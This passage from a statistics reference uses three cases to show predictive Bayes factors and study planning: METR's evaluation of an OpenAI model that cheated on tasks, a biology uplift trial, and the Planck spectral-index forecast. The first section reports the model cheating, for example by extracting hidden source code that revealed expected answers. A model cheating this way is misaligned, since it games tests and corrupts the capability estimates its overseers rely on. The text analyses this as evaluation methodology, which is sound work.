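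GPT-5.6 Sol produced a more serious problem. METR (2026) found that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a 16-hour task |
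|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 42% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 79% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | over 93% |

The last column is this reference's calculation, using the same slope as before. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

A tester can't find out which row is right by making more runs. If ten runs with cheating, each on a different 16-hour task, count as failures, they favour a 16-hour horizon over a 32-hour one by 35 to 1. If they count as successes, they favour the 32-hour horizon by 14 to 1. Discarding them leaves the odds unchanged. With a hundred such runs, the gap between counting them as failures and counting them as successes would be even larger. If a model cheats in 20% of its runs, counting those runs as successes instead of failures raises its scored success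 rate by 20 percentage points, however many runs the tester makes.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed all of them, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them. Discarding them assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task honestly, which is doubtful if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck. In this case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks.

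To fix this, the tester can change the likelihood or the data it describes, either by closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again or by agreeing on a scoring rule with the reviewer before seeing any results. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a small pilot with different instructions may be more useful than a large evaluation with the original ones. Without relying on the time horizon, METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

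### A trial with too few successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Hong and colleagues did a conventional power calculation for the trial, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the sequence. At those rates, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 90% power with about 75 people per group. The actual completion rates were 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet group and 5.2% (4 of 77) in the language-model group.

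To find out what a predictive Bayes factor would have added, let H0 be that language models make no difference and H1 that they multiply the odds of completion by ψ = 2.93, the ratio implied by the trial's assumed rates. Comparing how the completions divide between the groups removes the need for a prior on the overall completion rate. If *m* people complete the sequence and *k* of them had language models, then

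$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(k)=\frac{\psi^{k}}{\sum_{j}h(j)\,\psi^{j}},$$

where *h*(*j*) is the probability, if the groups do not differ, that *j* of the *m* completions fall in the language-model group. Fisher's exact test uses the same probabilities. Hong and colleagues switched to that test before they knew which group each participant was in, because they had too few completions for the test they had planned.

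The table gives the approximate chances of strong evidence with 75 people per group. The last column assumes both groups have the internet group's rate.

| Assumed completion rates (internet, language model) | Strong evidence for H1 if H1 is true | Strong evidence for H0 if H0 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8%, 40.4% (the trial's plan) | 75% | 64% |
| 12.0%, 27.0% (forecast by experts and superforecasters) | 57% | 48% |
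| 6.6%, 17.1% (observed internet rate, same odds ratio) | 45% | 26% |

The first row shows that the design's 90% power did not give it a 90% chance of producing strong evidence. The design was also worse at supporting "no difference" than at finding an effect. Raising the chance of strong evidence to 80% in both cases would have taken about 110 people per group under the trial's own assumptions, and about 280 per group at the observed internet rate.

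The second row uses a forecast from a companion study, which was lower than the trial's assumption but still about twice the observed rate. A planner who gave both sets of rates some weight would have thought an inconclusive result quite likely. Part of the gap between the assumption and the forecast comes from a correlation of 0.4 that Hong and colleagues assumed between two of the three tasks. They assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the tasks for the internet group. If the tasks were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would be 13%, close to the forecast. The correlation raised it to 18.8%.

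With nine completions, four of them in the language-model group, the Bayes factor is 0.17, which favours "no difference" over the planned effect by 5.7 to 1. This is inconclusive. Treating the assumed base rate of 18.8% as known would have been badly misleading. In the language-model group alone, four completions out of 77 favour a rate of 18.8% ("no difference") over 40.4% (the planned effect) by about 300 million to 1. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the low completion rate, which neither hypothesis predicted, so it provides almost no information about whether language models help.

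Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model after the fact, pooling results from all five tasks in the trial. It estimated that language models multiply the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of a similar kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 1 and the ratio of 2.15 that the plan had assumed, so the pooled data don't settle the question either. If the estimate for the core sequence is roughly normal on the log scale and its prior had little influence, the pooled data favour a ratio of 1 over 2.15 by about 3 to 1.

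The pooled ratio of 1.32 favors the language-model group, although the raw counts give a ratio of 0.79. The model reached the higher figure by using data from the other tasks, especially cell culture, which 68.8% of the language-model group completed compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling sparse data this way is sensible if the tasks resemble each other. But Hong and colleagues chose the model after seeing the results, so its 78% probability that language models help with the core sequence is weaker support than the same figure from a planned analysis.

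Hong and colleagues suggest a larger pilot. To have an 80% chance of strong evidence for whichever of 18.8% and 6.6% is the true rate, a pilot would need about 80 people, roughly the size of one arm of the trial. Choosing an outcome that more participants reach may be cheaper. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the language-model group than in the other group completed the step. These 22 results are far from independent, because someone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Even so, using progress through the steps as the main outcome would have given a planner results from most participants, instead of nine completions.

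### A forecast that came true

Trotta's 2007 forecast for the Planck satellite shows the method working under much better conditions. It gave a 93% chance of odds of more than about 150 to 1 against a spectral index of exactly 1 (a scale-invariant spectrum), and only about a 1% chance of weaker odds against that value.

Planck did find strong evidence against scale invariance. In 2018 the Planck Collaboration put the index at about 0.965 with a standard error of 0.004, more than eight standard errors below 1. With Trotta's prior, a normal approximation gives odds of more than a trillion to 1 against an index of 1. The approximation is inexact this far from 1, but the odds are still far beyond the cut-off.

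One success doesn't show that the 93% was well calibrated, since the same result would have been consistent with a forecast of 70%. The forecast's inputs are easier to check. Trotta assumed that Planck would measure the index with a standard error of 0.004, and it did. Existing data had put the index near 0.95 with a standard error of 0.015, and the final value was one of those standard errors away. The systematic shift that Trotta had warned about did not occur.

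The remaining uncertainty in Trotta's forecast was mostly about whether the index was 1. Existing odds of 17 to 1 against that value gave it a probability of 5.6%, close to the 6.1% chance that Planck would favour it. Planck was precise enough that its data would almost certainly be conclusive whichever hypothesis was true. In the AISI example, however, ten runs would probably be inconclusive even if one of the two hypotheses were exactly right.

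Planck's designers could also predict its measurement error before launch from the known properties of its detectors and well-tested physics. An evaluator has no comparable theory of how a model's runs will vary, or of how often it will exploit a flaw in the scoring. The spectral index also stayed the same between the old measurements and the new ones, whereas AISI's second test involved a changed model. Planck's temperature data and one type of its polarisation data also gave two nearly independent measurements of the index, and comparing them can expose an error in either one. Trotta calculated that the temperature data alone had a 92.6% chance of reaching the strong-evidence cut-off, and the polarisation data alone had a 90.3% chance.

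Trotta also showed how much the forecast depended on the analysis prior. Making the prior on the index five times as wide lowered the chance of strong evidence only to about 80%. The prior had to be more than 17 times as wide before Planck was more likely than not to favour an index of 1. The biology trial's forecast was much more sensitive to its assumptions. Replacing the assumed base rate with the observed one cut the chance of strong evidence for a true H0 from 64% to 26%.
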